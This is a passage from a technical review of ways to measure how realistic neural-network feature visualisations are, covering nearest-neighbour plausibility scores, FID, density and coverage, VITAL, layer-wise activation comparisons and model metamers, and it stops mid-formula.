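Confidence intervals should reflect both the choice of classes and the choice of networks. To account for the choice of classes, a researcher can compute the difference between two methods' scores on each class, draw 500 classes at random with replacement, and average their differences. After a thousand repetitions, the middle 95 per cent of the averages gives the interval. Using differences within each class matters because some classes are harder than others for every method. Making several visualisations per class, each from different starting noise, would show how much of the variation comes from the optimiser.

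For networks, the usual 95 per cent interval for an average over $n$ training runs is

$$\bar{x} \pm t_{n-1}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average, $s$ is the standard deviation between runs, and $t_{n-1}$ is a multiplier that is larger when there are fewer runs. With 3 runs, the interval extends 2.5 standard deviations either side of the average. With 10 it extends 0.7. Even 10 runs would leave an uncertainty of about 11 points in the k-NN result of Szyc and colleagues.

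All the images scored on one network share its features, so scores for 500 classes on 3 networks aren't 1,500 independent results. Szyc and colleagues recommend reporting intervals over several training runs, but acknowledge that this takes a lot of compute for large models. Using several publicly available networks takes less, but it mixes the effect of the seed with differences in architecture and training.

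### Testing the score on damaged photographs

Calibration gives the score a scale but doesn't show that a higher score means a less realistic image. One way to test this is to damage real photographs in small steps and check that the score rises with each step. *Gram-MMD* (Napolitano and Nguyen, 2026) used this method to choose the settings for its own realism measure.

Their measure starts from a Gram matrix, which records how strongly each pair of channels in a layer is active together:

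$$G = \frac{1}{HW} F F^{\top}$$

Here $F$ has one row for each channel and one column for each of the $H \times W$ positions. The matrix captures texture and discards where things are. Gram-MMD then compares two sets of images, $X$ and $Y$, through a similarity function $\kappa$ that is close to 1 for similar matrices and close to 0 for different ones:

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}\,\kappa(x, x') + \mathbb{E}\,\kappa(y, y') - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,\kappa(x, y)$$

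where $x$ and $x'$ come from $X$, and $y$ and $y'$ from $Y$. The result is zero when the two sets have the same distribution and grows as images within each set become more alike than images from different sets.

For the test, Napolitano and Nguyen took 50 photographs from MS-COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, and applied 20 kinds of distortion at 10 strengths each. This gave 200 groups of 50 damaged images. They measured the distance from each group to a set of clean photographs and calculated two rank correlations between distance and strength. Without ties, these are

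$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum_i \delta_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}, \qquad \tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the right order} - \text{pairs in the wrong order}}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Spearman's $\rho$ uses the difference between each step's position in the sequence and its rank by distance, while Kendall's $\tau$ compares how many pairs of steps are in the same order in both rankings with how many are in the opposite order. Both equal 1 if the distance rises at every step. If 2 neighbouring steps out of 10 are swapped, $\rho$ is 0.99 and $\tau$ is 0.96.

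The Gram-MMD study averaged the correlation $\rho$ over 20 distortions for each of 780 combinations of network, layer and width of the similarity function. Eleven of the best 20 combinations used DC-AE, a network trained to compress and reconstruct images, and only one used the classifier VGG19. VGG19 tended to do better in earlier layers, the compression networks did better in later ones, and DINOv2, a transformer trained without labels, did well in its middle layers, so it would be unwise to pick a layer for the plausibility score by depth alone. However, Gram-MMD compares sets of textures, so its best layers may not be the best for k-NN distance.

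The protocol has some flaws that are easy to fix. Pixelation has only two strengths across its ten steps, because it uses 2-pixel blocks for the first five and 3-pixel blocks for the last five. Even a perfect measure would give equal distances within each half, which limits $\rho$ to 0.87. Lens blur and motion blur have the same problem. The distortions are also mild, with Gaussian blur never wider than 0.4 pixels and JPEG quality never below 72. Visualisations differ from photographs far more than these distorted images do, so a measure could pass this test and still fail to rank visualisations.

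The choice of clean photographs also matters. In one version of the test, Napolitano and Nguyen compared the damaged images with their own originals. This is fairly easy, since more damage usually moves an image further from its original. In the other version, they compared the damaged images with 50 unrelated photographs, which is closer to how a plausibility score works.

### How Gram-MMD did on other images

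After choosing the settings, Napolitano and Nguyen tested them on KADID-10k, which contains 10,125 distorted photographs with human quality ratings. They sorted the images by rating into 125 groups of 81 and measured each group's distance from 1,000 MS-COCO photographs. Gram-MMD followed the ratings more closely than CMMD, which applies the same kind of set comparison to features from CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. They are inconsistent about whether a high rating means more damage or less, but the negative correlation they report makes sense only if high ratings mean better images, which is probably what they intended. The test also isn't fully independent, because all 20 distortions they used to choose the settings are among KADID-10k's 25.

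A test on 480 AI-generated images, each rated for realism by at least 23 people, is more relevant to synthetic pictures. Napolitano and Nguyen sorted the images into 24 groups of 20 and found that groups with higher ratings were closer to real photographs by Gram-MMD. CMMD followed the ratings among the less realistic images but not among the most realistic. Averaging over groups hides errors on single images, so the test doesn't show that Gram-MMD can rank two individual pictures.

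In their last test, Napolitano and Nguyen compared computer-generated street scenes and real photographs of cars in other settings with real street photographs. CMMD scored the generated scenes as slightly closer (0.494, against 0.517 for the car photographs), while Gram-MMD scored the car photographs as closer. They regard CMMD's ordering as a mistake. It is a mistake for a measure of pure realism, but a plausibility score should take content into account, since a realistic photograph of a car isn't a plausible image of a white shark. This is another reason to report early and late layers separately.

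### Adapting the test to visualisations

A researcher can test a plausibility score in the same way by damaging held-out photographs of a class and leaving the reference set untouched. If the undamaged originals were among the references, the score would mostly measure each damaged image's distance from its own original. Calculating the correlation for each photograph, as well as for group averages, would show whether the score works on single images.

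The distortions should resemble the faults of real visualisations, such as repeated fragments, oversaturated colours and high-frequency noise. It would be especially useful to scramble a photograph's phases in steps while keeping its frequency magnitudes, so that the final image has a natural spectrum but shows nothing recognisable. If the score barely rises as the phases are scrambled, a natural spectrum alone is enough for a low score, and MACO images would have an unfair advantage.

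A score that passes all these tests could still rank visualisation methods wrongly. Rank correlation only checks the order of steps within one kind of damage, so a score can pass every check and still be worse for a slightly blurred image than for a shark with three heads. MACO, Fourier and CBR images have different kinds of faults, so comparing them requires an outside standard for how much each kind matters, such as people's judgements of which images look more real.

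## Do other measures of realism agree with it?

Other measures of realism only partly agree with the plausibility score. Most come from research on image generators, where researchers want to know whether generated images look real and vary as much as real ones. *CADMA* (2026), a study of such measures, separates those that score individual images from those that compare a whole generated set with the real data. The distinction matters for feature visualisations because researchers often make only one or a few per class.

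### The realism score and precision

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues proposed the plausibility score's closest relative in 2019. They draw a ball around each real image $x_i$ in feature space, with a radius $\rho_i$ that just reaches its $k$-th nearest real neighbour. The realism score of an image $v$ is

$$R(v) = \max_i \frac{\rho_i}{\lVert f(v) - f(x_i) \rVert_2}$$

A value of 1 or more means $v$ lies inside at least one ball. If every ball had the same radius $\rho$, the realism score would be $\rho$ divided by the distance to the nearest photograph. It would then rank images as a single-layer plausibility score does, except that a higher score is better.

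The rankings can differ because photographs in sparse regions have larger balls. Suppose an ordinary shark photograph has a radius of 1 and a photograph of a shark on a boat deck has a radius of 3. Visualisation A is 2 away from the ordinary photograph and 10 from the unusual one. Visualisation B is 8 away from the ordinary photograph and 2.7 from the unusual one. A has the better plausibility score, 2 against 2.7, but B has the better realism score, 1.1 against 0.5. To reduce the influence of unusual photographs, Kynkäänniemi and colleagues leave out the half of the balls with the largest radii. This would probably exclude the boat-deck photograph's ball, and A would then have the better realism score too.

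Precision is the share of generated images that lie inside at least one of the full set of balls. Recall draws balls around the generated images instead and counts how many real images fall inside them. Precision may be too coarse for visualisations. If every MACO and Fourier image lies outside all the balls, both methods have a precision of 0, even if one method's images are twice as far away. The realism score would still rank the two methods.

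### Density and coverage

According to *M3-Score* (2026), Naeem and colleagues showed that precision and recall are very sensitive to outliers and don't reach their maximum even when the two distributions are identical. In 2020 they proposed two replacements that use only the balls around the $N$ real images. For $M$ generated images,

$$\text{density} = \frac{1}{kM} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\lVert f(v_m) - f(x_i) \rVert_2 \le \rho_i\big]$$

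$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\text{some } v_m \text{ lies within } \rho_i \text{ of } x_i\big]$$

Density counts how many balls each generated image lies in, and coverage counts how many balls contain at least one generated image. Suppose one mislabelled photograph has an enormous ball, and all ten visualisations lie in that ball and no other. Precision is then 1. With $k = 5$, density is 0.2, and with 1,000 photographs, coverage is 0.001.

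On average, a new real photograph lies in $k$ balls and so contributes 1 to density. An image near the crowded centre of its class may lie in many more balls and contribute 2 or 3, so a method could get an excellent density by producing the same typical image every time. For this reason, *Velocity Scaling in Flow Matching* (2026) advises reading density together with coverage. Coverage is of little use for judging a single visualisation, because even a real photograph would cover only $k/N$ of the balls on average, or 0.5 per cent with $k = 5$ and $N = 1{,}000$.

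### Kernel distances

Kernel distances compare two sets through the average similarity of pairs of images, like the MMD in the Gram-MMD study. The best known is the Kernel Inception Distance (KID), which uses Inception-v3 features and the similarity function

$$\kappa(x, y) = \left(\frac{x^{\top} y}{d} + 1\right)^3$$

where $d$ is the number of features. KID needs a set of images, but a similar calculation works for one. With a Gaussian similarity function of width $h$, a visualisation's score could be

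$$s_h(v) = -2h^2 \log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert f(v) - f(x_i) \rVert_2^2}{2h^2}\right)\right)$$

When $h$ is very small, the nearest photograph dominates the sum and $s_h$ approaches the squared nearest-neighbour distance, so the plausibility score is close to a kernel score with a very narrow width. When $h$ is very large, $s_h$ approaches the average squared distance to all the photographs, which ranks images by their distance from the class mean.

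| Measure | Can it score one image? | What it mainly detects |
|---|---|---|
| Plausibility score | Yes | Distance from the nearest photograph |
| Realism score | Yes | The same, relative to local spacing |
| Precision | Only as inside or outside | Images outside the region of real ones |
| Density | Yes, as a count of balls | Images in sparse or empty regions |
| Recall, coverage | No | Missing kinds of image |
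| FID | No | Differences in mean and covariance |
| KID | No | Differences in mean, covariance and skewness |

### How far the measures agree

In *What FID Hides*, Chen (2026) tested twelve existing measures and a new one, ZID, on Inception features of small CIFAR-10 photographs. Each trial took two samples of 200 real images, altered the features in the second sample and checked whether a measure detected the difference. Detection rates are in per cent, and since the test allows 5 per cent false alarms, a rate near 5 means that the measure detected nothing.

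| | Spread reduced by 5% | Random noise added | All features shifted | Two of ten classes removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FID | 8 | 7 | 67 | 93 |
| KID | 6 | 7 | 97 | 88 |
| Density | 96 | 86 | 15 | 6 |
| Coverage | 18 | 39 | 10 | 86 |
| Recall | 68 | 26 | 5 | 10 |

FID and KID agree closely, but density, the measure in this table most like the plausibility score, succeeds and fails in the opposite cases. In a wider test of eight alterations, density was the best of the thirteen measures at detecting features that had moved outside the region of real images, at 93 per cent.

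A measure can detect a difference without scoring it correctly. Reducing the spread moves every image towards the centre, where the balls are crowded, so density would tend to rise and nearest-neighbour distances would tend to fall. Both changes would count as improvements, even though the images had become less varied. Chen also altered feature vectors instead of images, so the experiment doesn't show how the measures rank visible faults.

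FID's emphasis also depends on the collection of real images. *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset* (2026) finds that FID follows precision more closely on face photographs, which are fairly alike, and recall more closely on varied collections such as ImageNet. The plausibility score resembles precision and ignores variety. This may partly explain why MACO's lead over Fourier was only 2 to 8 per cent by FID but 19 to 40 per cent by plausibility.

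### How VITAL matches real activations

VITAL, the method of Görgün and colleagues, is a useful test because it makes images by optimising something close to the plausibility score. For a class, it takes 50 random training photographs and passes them through the network. In each channel of a chosen layer, it sorts the activations at the $D$ positions from smallest to largest and averages the sorted lists:

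$$t_{c,j} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} a_{c,(j)}(x_i)$$

Here $a_{c,(j)}(x_i)$ is the $j$-th smallest activation of channel $c$ for photograph $x_i$. VITAL then starts from a random image $x$ and adjusts its pixels to reduce the difference between its own sorted lists and these averages:

$$\mathcal{L}_\ell(x) = \frac{1}{CD}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\sum_{j=1}^{D}\big(a_{c,(j)}(x) - t_{c,j}\big)^2$$

The total loss is the sum of the losses at the chosen layers, usually five, and can include small penalties for noisy or extreme pixels. For a class visualisation, it doesn't include the logit, so the class affects the loss only through the choice of photographs.

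Sorting a channel's activations discourages repeated features without fixing their positions. Suppose a beak channel has four positions, and two photographs give the activations (0, 8, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 6). Their sorted lists average to (0, 0, 0.5, 7). A visualisation with one beak, (7, 0, 0, 0), has a loss of 0.06, even though its beak is in a different place from the beak in either photograph. A visualisation with three beaks, (7, 7, 0, 7), has a loss of 22.8.

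The loss treats each channel separately, so it doesn't directly require the beak to be on the head. Görgün and colleagues acknowledge that matching distributions loses local detail and can produce unrealistic structure, as in their image of a Persian cat. When they matched only early layers of ResNet50, they got mostly colours and textures. Deeper layers added shape but also more high-frequency noise.

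### VITAL's automatic results

Görgün and colleagues made three visualisations per ImageNet class with each method. They measured FID, the share of images that the visualised network assigned to the right class, and the share that CLIP did. CLIP has no fixed list of classes, so they averaged its text features over 80 phrases such as "a photo of a" followed by the class name, and chose the class whose text was most similar to the image. These are the results for ResNet50:

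| | FID | ResNet50 accuracy | CLIP accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | – | – | 69.11% |
| VITAL | 58.79 | 99.90% | 66.62% |
| DeepInversion, batches of 64 | 35.76 | 100.00% | 29.90% |
| MACO, 224 pixels | 360.74 | 29.43% | 12.87% |
| Fourier, 224 pixels | 422.44 | 21.30% | 6.73% |

DeepInversion optimises the logits of a batch of images while keeping the mean and variance of their features close to those recorded during the network's training. This is close to optimising FID, which compares feature means and covariances. DeepInversion has the best FID, but CLIP correctly classifies fewer than half as many of its images as of VITAL's. With one image per batch, DeepInversion's FID rises to 123.77 and CLIP's accuracy falls to 4.73 per cent.

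In Görgün and colleagues' test, ResNet50 recognised only 29 per cent of the MACO images optimised for it. This is surprisingly low, because Fel and colleagues found that outside classifiers recognised 64 to 91 per cent of MACO images on average. The networks differ, but the way the images were prepared may matter too. MACO's optimiser enlarges small crops, so if Görgün and colleagues classified each image as a whole, its patterns would have been smaller in the network's input than during optimisation. Accuracy fell to 2 per cent for MACO images 1,024 pixels wide, even though Görgün and colleagues found those easier for people to read.

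Their comparison includes a test missing from the MACO ablation study. They gave Fourier the same crops and noise as MACO, so the two methods differed mainly in whether they fixed the frequency magnitudes. CLIP recognised more of MACO's images on all five networks, such as 17.5 per cent against 10.3 per cent for Fourier on ViT-L-32. This is better evidence that fixing the magnitudes helps than the 29-point difference in the ablation study.

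### The ranking depends on the features

The main VITAL paper says that its FID scores use ResNet50's penultimate layer. However, for the other four networks, the values in its table match the supplement's column for each network's own features. The supplement gives both versions:

| | MACO, ResNet50 features | Fourier, ResNet50 features | MACO, own features | Fourier, own features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
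| ConvNeXt | 369.64 | 453.91 | 62.55 | 59.60 |
| DenseNet121 | 418.60 | 409.89 | 1.80 | 1.63 |
| ViT-L-16 | 371.54 | 447.56 | 946.96 | 990.51 |
| ViT-L-32 | 280.77 | 331.86 | 2,318.90 | 1,983.09 |

On ConvNeXt and ViT-L-32, MACO scores better than Fourier when the score is computed with ResNet50 features, but worse when it is computed with the network's own features. The images and the formula are the same, so only the features can explain the reversal. On the other two networks, both sets of features give the same ranking, with Fourier ahead on DenseNet121 and MACO ahead on ViT-L-16.

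FID values from different feature extractors aren't comparable. MACO's DenseNet121 images have an FID more than a thousand times lower than its ViT-L-32 images when each set is scored with its own network's features, but the ViT-L-32 images are more realistic when both sets are scored with ResNet50's features.

The choice of features matters less when the images have similar faults. In *The FID Lottery*, Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026) trained the same image generator 25 times with different random seeds. FID ranked the versions almost identically whether it used Inception or DINOv2 features, with rank correlations of at least 0.94. MACO and Fourier images have different kinds of faults, and networks may differ in how sensitive they are to each. VITAL beats both methods on every network with either set of features, so its lead is more robust than MACO's lead over Fourier.

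The reversals concern FID, but they strengthen the case for computing plausibility with a second network too.

### When a method optimises the measure

The way a VITAL image is made should almost guarantee it a low plausibility score. If the sorted lists match exactly, each channel's average over positions equals its average over the 50 reference photographs, so a score that averages over positions would place the image exactly at the mean of its references.

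That position can be closer to the photographs than another photograph would be. Suppose every photograph is a distance $r$ from the class mean, each in an unrelated direction. Two photographs are then $\sqrt{2}\,r$, or about $1.41r$, apart. The mean of $n$ references is this far from a new photograph:

$$r\sqrt{1 + \frac{1}{n}}$$

With $n = 50$, the distance is $1.01r$. A perfect VITAL image would score 29 per cent lower than a real photograph, even if its shapes were wrong. Real classes contain groups of similar photographs, which would narrow or reverse the gap, but the example shows that a low score can mean only that an image is average.

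Görgün and colleagues drew a two-dimensional map of ResNet50's penultimate features for five dog breeds. VITAL's images were at the centres of the right clusters, while the Fourier and MACO images were all at a single point away from the photographs. DeepInversion's images were also in the right clusters, but the dogs in them were hard to recognise. Maps of this kind distort distances, so they are only rough evidence.

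The choice of reference photographs can also favour a method unfairly. When Görgün and colleagues reduced VITAL's references from 50 to 5, its FID improved from 58.79 to 40.30, but CLIP's accuracy fell from 66.62 to 57.60 per cent. In the simple example above, the average of 5 photographs is $0.89r$ from each of them and the average of 50 is $0.99r$, so using fewer references looks better. The ranking reverses for new photographs, which are $1.10r$ from the average of 5 and $1.01r$ from the average of 50. Anyone scoring VITAL should therefore exclude the photographs it used from the reference set.

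Chen shows that images optimised for a measure can score well on it without looking realistic. Chen started with 512 images of random noise and changed their pixels only to match the mean and covariance of ImageNet's Inception features. The results still looked like noise, yet they had a better FID (24.7) than real photographs that weren't in the reference set (58.6). The photographs' poor score also shows how large FID's small-sample bias can be with about 500 images, the number in the MACO benchmark. Chen didn't test nearest-neighbour distance, but an optimiser could lower it just as directly.

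Methods with a learned prior have a different advantage, because the prior may add realistic detail that has nothing to do with the unit. In *Structured Visual Landscape*, Zhao and colleagues (2026) generate images that strongly activate a brain region or an artificial unit. They encode a photograph with CLIP, move the code towards codes associated with strong activation, and give the result to a fixed diffusion model, a generator that turns noise into an image step by step. They warn that biases in the generator and in CLIP may carry over into the images.

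A learned prior doesn't guarantee a low FID. For seven brain regions, images from one method that used a diffusion model had FIDs of 137 to 178, compared with 189 to 256 for an earlier diffusion-based method. Images for a single region probably vary much less than ordinary photographs, which raises FID but doesn't necessarily raise nearest-neighbour distance.

### The case for optimising realism

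A method that optimises for realism may still make better images, since resemblance to real activations is a reasonable goal for a visualisation. The only problem is using the same measure as independent evidence that the images are realistic.

CLIP gives VITAL a fairer test because VITAL doesn't use CLIP during optimisation. Across five networks, CLIP recognised 56 to 68 per cent of VITAL's images, compared with 4 to 18 per cent of MACO's. For ViT-L-16, it recognised a higher share of VITAL's images than of real photographs (68 against 65 per cent), so its accuracy measures how recognisable an image is more than how realistic it is. VITAL also did well in a user study.

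Staying close to real images needn't weaken the activation either. Görgün and colleagues visualised 90 units inside ResNet50 and compared each unit's response to the visualisations with its response to the 50 real images that activated it most. They report an AUROC of 0.56 for VITAL and 0.26 for MACO, where a value below 0.5 means the real images usually produced the stronger response. For these units, VITAL takes its references from the image patches that activate the unit most. Using the same patches would extend the plausibility score beyond logits.

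VITAL also avoids a separate generator, but it still takes content from outside the unit. When Görgün and colleagues corrupted the reference photographs, CLIP's accuracy in classifying the visualisations fell to as low as 47 per cent, while ResNet50 still classified nearly all of them correctly. A VITAL image therefore depends heavily on its reference photographs, and may show features that are typical of those photographs but don't matter to the unit.

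### Later uses of the score

Few researchers seem to have used the plausibility score since 2023. Fel reprints the original results in his thesis. Görgün and colleagues use MACO as a baseline but report FID, classification accuracy and CLIP accuracy instead of plausibility. Others are probably reluctant to use the score because, without a published implementation, they can't compare new scores with the original ones.

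*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) uses the word "plausibility" in a different sense. In that paper, people write short descriptions of what a unit detects, and a description's plausibility is the average CLIP similarity between the text and crops from the nine images that activate the unit most. This score doesn't measure whether a synthetic image looks real.

The nearest recent equivalent comes from medical imaging. In *Evaluating Synthetic Skin Lesion Images for Classifier Training*, Kumarasinghe, Bui and Ghanbarzadeh (2026) generated 275,472 pictures of skin lesions and used each of 16 measures to select 8,012 of them. They trained a classifier on each selection and tested it on real photographs. One measure, called Realism, is a generated picture's distance to the third-nearest real photograph in DINOv2's features.

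Selecting the images with the smallest distances gave the best classifier for three of the seven lesion types, including melanoma, but averaged over all seven it did worse than choosing images at random. Selecting by similarity to the class centre did slightly better than random, and selecting by FID with Inception features did best. Kumarasinghe and colleagues ran each single-image measure only once, so small differences between those measures mean little.

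They also point out that a generated image can be very close to a real one because the generator has copied it. FID with Inception features gave the best score to the group of images closest to the training photographs. Nearest-neighbour distance has the same weakness in a more direct form, because an exact copy of a reference photograph gets a perfect score of zero.

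## Does a small distance mean that the network, or a person, sees a natural image?

An optimised image can be very close to a real one in one layer but produce quite different activations in earlier layers, and a person may see only static. The plausibility score doesn't directly measure how the network processes an image or how the image looks to a person, which are separate questions.

### Comparing activations layer by layer

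If a "cat" visualisation shows how a classifier recognises cats, it should activate many of the same units as photographs of cats do. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Don't trust your eyes*, using Inception-V1, an older ImageNet classifier. They picked ten classes at random and made ten visualisations for each with the method of Olah and colleagues. They then recorded the activations in the network's 138 layers and sub-layers, both for these visualisations and for ImageNet validation photographs that the network classified correctly.

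To compare two images in a layer, they ranked each image's activations from lowest to highest and computed Spearman's correlation between the two rankings. They then placed the result between two baselines, much as one can calibrate a distance against real photographs:

$$\tilde{s}_\ell = \frac{s_\ell^{\text{vis}} - s_\ell^{\text{diff}}}{s_\ell^{\text{same}} - s_\ell^{\text{diff}}}$$

Here $s_\ell^{\text{vis}}$ is the average correlation in layer $\ell$ between visualisations and photographs of the same class. The baselines $s_\ell^{\text{same}}$ and $s_\ell^{\text{diff}}$ are the average correlations between two photographs of the same class and of different classes. The scaled similarity is 1 if visualisations are as similar to photographs of their class as those photographs are to each other, and 0 if they are only as similar to them as photographs of other classes are. For example, if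 $s_\ell^{\text{same}} = 0.40$, $s_\ell^{\text{diff}} = 0.30$ and $s_\ell^{\text{vis}} = 0.31$, the scaled similarity is 0.1.

The scaled similarity was roughly 0 throughout the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. A value of 0 means that a "cat" visualisation was about as similar to photographs of cats as a photograph of a pizza is. Cosine similarity and Pearson correlation gave the same pattern. Geirhos and colleagues accept that a good visualisation may differ from photographs in low-level features such as colour, but they expected more agreement in the middle layers, which respond to parts of objects. They conclude that feature visualisations do not explain how neural networks process natural images.

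That conclusion is broader than the experiment, which covers one network, one visualisation method and ten classes. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that other networks might give different results, and they didn't test MACO. They also sampled the image pairs, because comparing every pair of photographs from different classes would have taken about 1,800 years of computing. But the pattern appears across dozens of layers and three measures of similarity, so sampling is unlikely to explain it.

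A scaled similarity of 0 also doesn't mean that the network processes an image as unnatural. An ordinary photograph of a pizza would get about 0 when compared with photographs of cats. The check therefore shows that the visualisations lack one part of plausibility, the activation pattern typical of their class. It doesn't distinguish an image that looks like nothing from an ordinary photograph of something else.

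### Is it only because the images are unfamiliar?

A reviewer asked whether visualisations fail the check simply because they are out-of-distribution, so Geirhos and colleagues recomputed the two baselines with other photographs. ImageNet-V2 contains new photographs of the ImageNet classes, on which standard classifiers lose roughly 10 to 15 per cent accuracy. NINCO contains photographs of things that belong to none of those classes. Except in the last few layers, NINCO photographs of the same kind of thing remained much more similar to each other than the visualisations were to ImageNet photographs, and the result for ImageNet-V2 was the same. If unfamiliarity alone disrupted processing, the network would have shown little similarity between those NINCO photographs, and the visualisations would have scored much higher against this weaker baseline.

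This rules out the simplest explanation, that any unfamiliar image loses its resemblance to others of its class. A larger shift away from ImageNet could still be the explanation, because NINCO consists of real photographs and visualisations may be much further from ImageNet than those are, as Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge.

The control also compares NINCO photographs only with each other, while the original check compares visualisations with photographs. Two images from the same unusual collection can share whatever makes them unusual. A closer control would compare ImageNet-V2 photographs, or drawings of the same classes, with ordinary ImageNet photographs. If the drawings also scored near 0 in the middle layers, an unusual style could explain much of the result.

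### How a good score can hide a mismatch

The rise in similarity near the output is weak evidence that the visualisations become more natural there, because maximising a class logit already produces some agreement in late layers. Geirhos and colleagues add that similar activations in a late layer can result from different activations in earlier layers. An image could therefore get an excellent plausibility score from late layers alone, even if its activations in the middle layers do not resemble those of any photograph of its class.

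Adding earlier layers helps only if the reader can see the distance in each layer separately. Suppose distances in nine layers are calibrated so that 0 is typical of photographs of the class and 1 is typical of other photographs. One visualisation might have a distance of 1.0 in the first six layers and 0.1 in the last three, and another might have 0.7 in all nine. Both add up to 6.3, but the first matches its class only in the last three layers, where the optimiser pushed it to, while the second is moderately unusual in every layer.

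The check of Geirhos and colleagues and the plausibility score can also disagree within a single layer. Correlation ignores the size of the activations and Euclidean distance doesn't. Suppose a photograph produces the activations (1, 2, 3) in a layer with three units:

| Visualisation | Spearman correlation | Distance | Distance after scaling to unit length |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 8, 12) | 1 | 11.2 | 0 |
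| (3, 2, 1) | −1 | 2.8 | 0.76 |

The first visualisation activates the units in exactly the right proportions but four times as strongly, and its raw distance is much larger. The second reverses the order of the units, yet its smaller distance makes it look much more plausible. This matters in practice because visualisations usually produce substantially larger activations than natural images, as Geirhos and colleagues note. Without scaling to unit length, a large distance may mean that the pattern is wrong or only that it is too strong. Reporting the length of the feature vector alongside the distance would let readers tell which.

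Geirhos and colleagues also average over many photographs, so a visualisation that resembles only one unusual photograph would score poorly on their check, even though its nearest-neighbour distance is small.

Geirhos and colleagues call their check necessary but not sufficient for trusting a visualisation. They give the example of a network trained on photographs in which every cow stands on grass. A unit might respond only to the grass, while its visualisation shows a realistic cow in a meadow. The image would pass the check because it activates the usual units, and the viewer would wrongly conclude that the unit detects cows. It would also get a good plausibility score. Geirhos and colleagues also show that someone with access to a network can make its visualisations misleading while hardly changing its behaviour on photographs.

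### Why different images can share a representation

It is harder to infer from activations whether a person would find an image natural, because layers discard information. Many networks use ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero, so inputs of −3 and −5 both become zero. Pooling, which merges neighbouring positions, discards information about where a feature was. If two images produce exactly the same activations in a layer that all later computation passes through, later layers cannot distinguish them.

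Counting dimensions shows how much freedom this can leave. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and the penultimate layer of a ResNet-50 has 2,048. Near any given image there are at least

$$150{,}528 - 2{,}048 = 148{,}480$$

independent directions in which small changes to the pixels leave those 2,048 numbers unchanged, to a first approximation. Some of these changes would be invisible. Others might add noise or break up shapes.

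The output of the same network's first main stage has 802,816 numbers, more than the image itself, so the image may not be able to change much while still matching all of them. It can again change more if the score averages each channel over all positions, which reduces that output to 256 numbers.

### Images that match in the network but not to people

Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, tested how such images look to people. In vision science, metamers are physically different stimuli that an observer can't tell apart, such as two mixtures of light that appear as the same yellow. A model metamer is an image that produces nearly the same activations as a given photograph in one stage of a network. Feather and colleagues started from random noise and adjusted it over 24,000 steps to reduce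 the relative difference

$$\frac{\lVert A - A' \rVert}{\lVert A \rVert}$$

where $A$ contains the photograph's activations and $A'$ those of the new image. They matched every activation at every position, which is stricter than matching channel averages.

They kept a metamer only if it matched the photograph better, on three measures, than any of a million random pairs of images matched each other. The network also had to assign the metamer and the photograph to the same category. If the photograph were in the reference set, the metamer's nearest-neighbour distance in that stage would be close to zero.

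The photographs came from 16 everyday categories, with 25 in each. Participants saw an image for 300 milliseconds, then a noise pattern, and then chose one of 16 icons. A person who guesses is right about 6 per cent of the time. In an earlier laboratory version of the task, people were right about 89 per cent of the time on ordinary photographs, and the online participants did at least as well.

Feather and colleagues ran this test on ten standard image classifiers, five of them trained on larger datasets. People could recognise metamers from early stages, but their accuracy fell at later stages and was close to chance at the last ones. The networks classified the same images as accurately as the original photographs. Many late-stage metamers looked like noise, and people's wrong answers showed no reliable pattern, so the images didn't suggest a consistent wrong category.

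The result held for networks trained without labels, and for networks trained on images with altered textures to make them rely more on shape. Poor optimisation doesn't explain it, because the activations usually matched with correlations close to 1, and the small differences in match quality didn't predict which metamers people recognised. Two speech-recognition networks had the same problem, with late-stage metamers that sounded like noise.

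These images show that an image can have a distance close to zero in a late layer, and so score as plausible, even when people recognise nothing in it. The experiment doesn't show how often this happens with ordinary visualisations, because Feather and colleagues optimised the match itself, whereas MACO and Fourier optimise a logit. The risk is greatest for methods such as VITAL that deliberately match features, although VITAL matches several layers at once and its images did well with human viewers.

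In early layers, by contrast, a small distance is good evidence that an image looks natural, but few images other than near-copies of a photograph will achieve it if the comparison keeps every spatial position. People can recognise metamers from these layers mainly because the metamers closely resemble the original photographs.

### Training and regularisers change the answer

Adversarial training teaches a network to classify adversarial images correctly. Feather and colleagues found that metamers from networks trained this way were consistently easier for people to recognise, while training with random alterations of the same size didn't have this effect. Even so, people never recognised the late-stage metamers as well as they recognised photographs.

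A network that resists adversarial images doesn't necessarily have recognisable metamers. Across 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation between resistance and recognisability was only 0.31 and not statistically significant. Two networks with about the same resistance could have very different metamers. Anyone choosing a judging network for its closeness to human perception would have to test that closeness directly.

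Nanda, Majumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?*, found a much larger effect of adversarial training with an easier task. They started from noise and optimised an image to match a photograph's representation. Then they asked people whether the result looked more like the photograph or the starting noise. These are the percentages of answers that chose the photograph, for ImageNet classifiers:

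| | Standard training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.0 | 93.2 |
| ResNet50 | 5.3 | 99.5 |
| VGG16 | 0.0 | 95.5 |

A high percentage here doesn't mean that the images looked natural, because an image with blurred outlines and the right colours would resemble the photograph more than noise does. Feather and colleagues asked people to name the object, which is harder. Adversarial training wasn't always effective, and an adversarially trained VGG16 reached only 39 per cent on CIFAR-10.

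Nanda and colleagues also explain why earlier researchers had reached conflicting conclusions about whether late layers preserve what people see. *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them* (2014) had reconstructed images from the layers of an early classifier and described all the convolutional ones as keeping a photographically faithful, if increasingly fuzzy, record of the original. But its reconstructions included a penalty that favours smooth images. Nanda and colleagues write the general objective as

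$$\frac{\lVert g(x_t) - g(x) \rVert_2}{\lVert g(x_t) \rVert_2} + \lambda \mathcal{R}(x)$$

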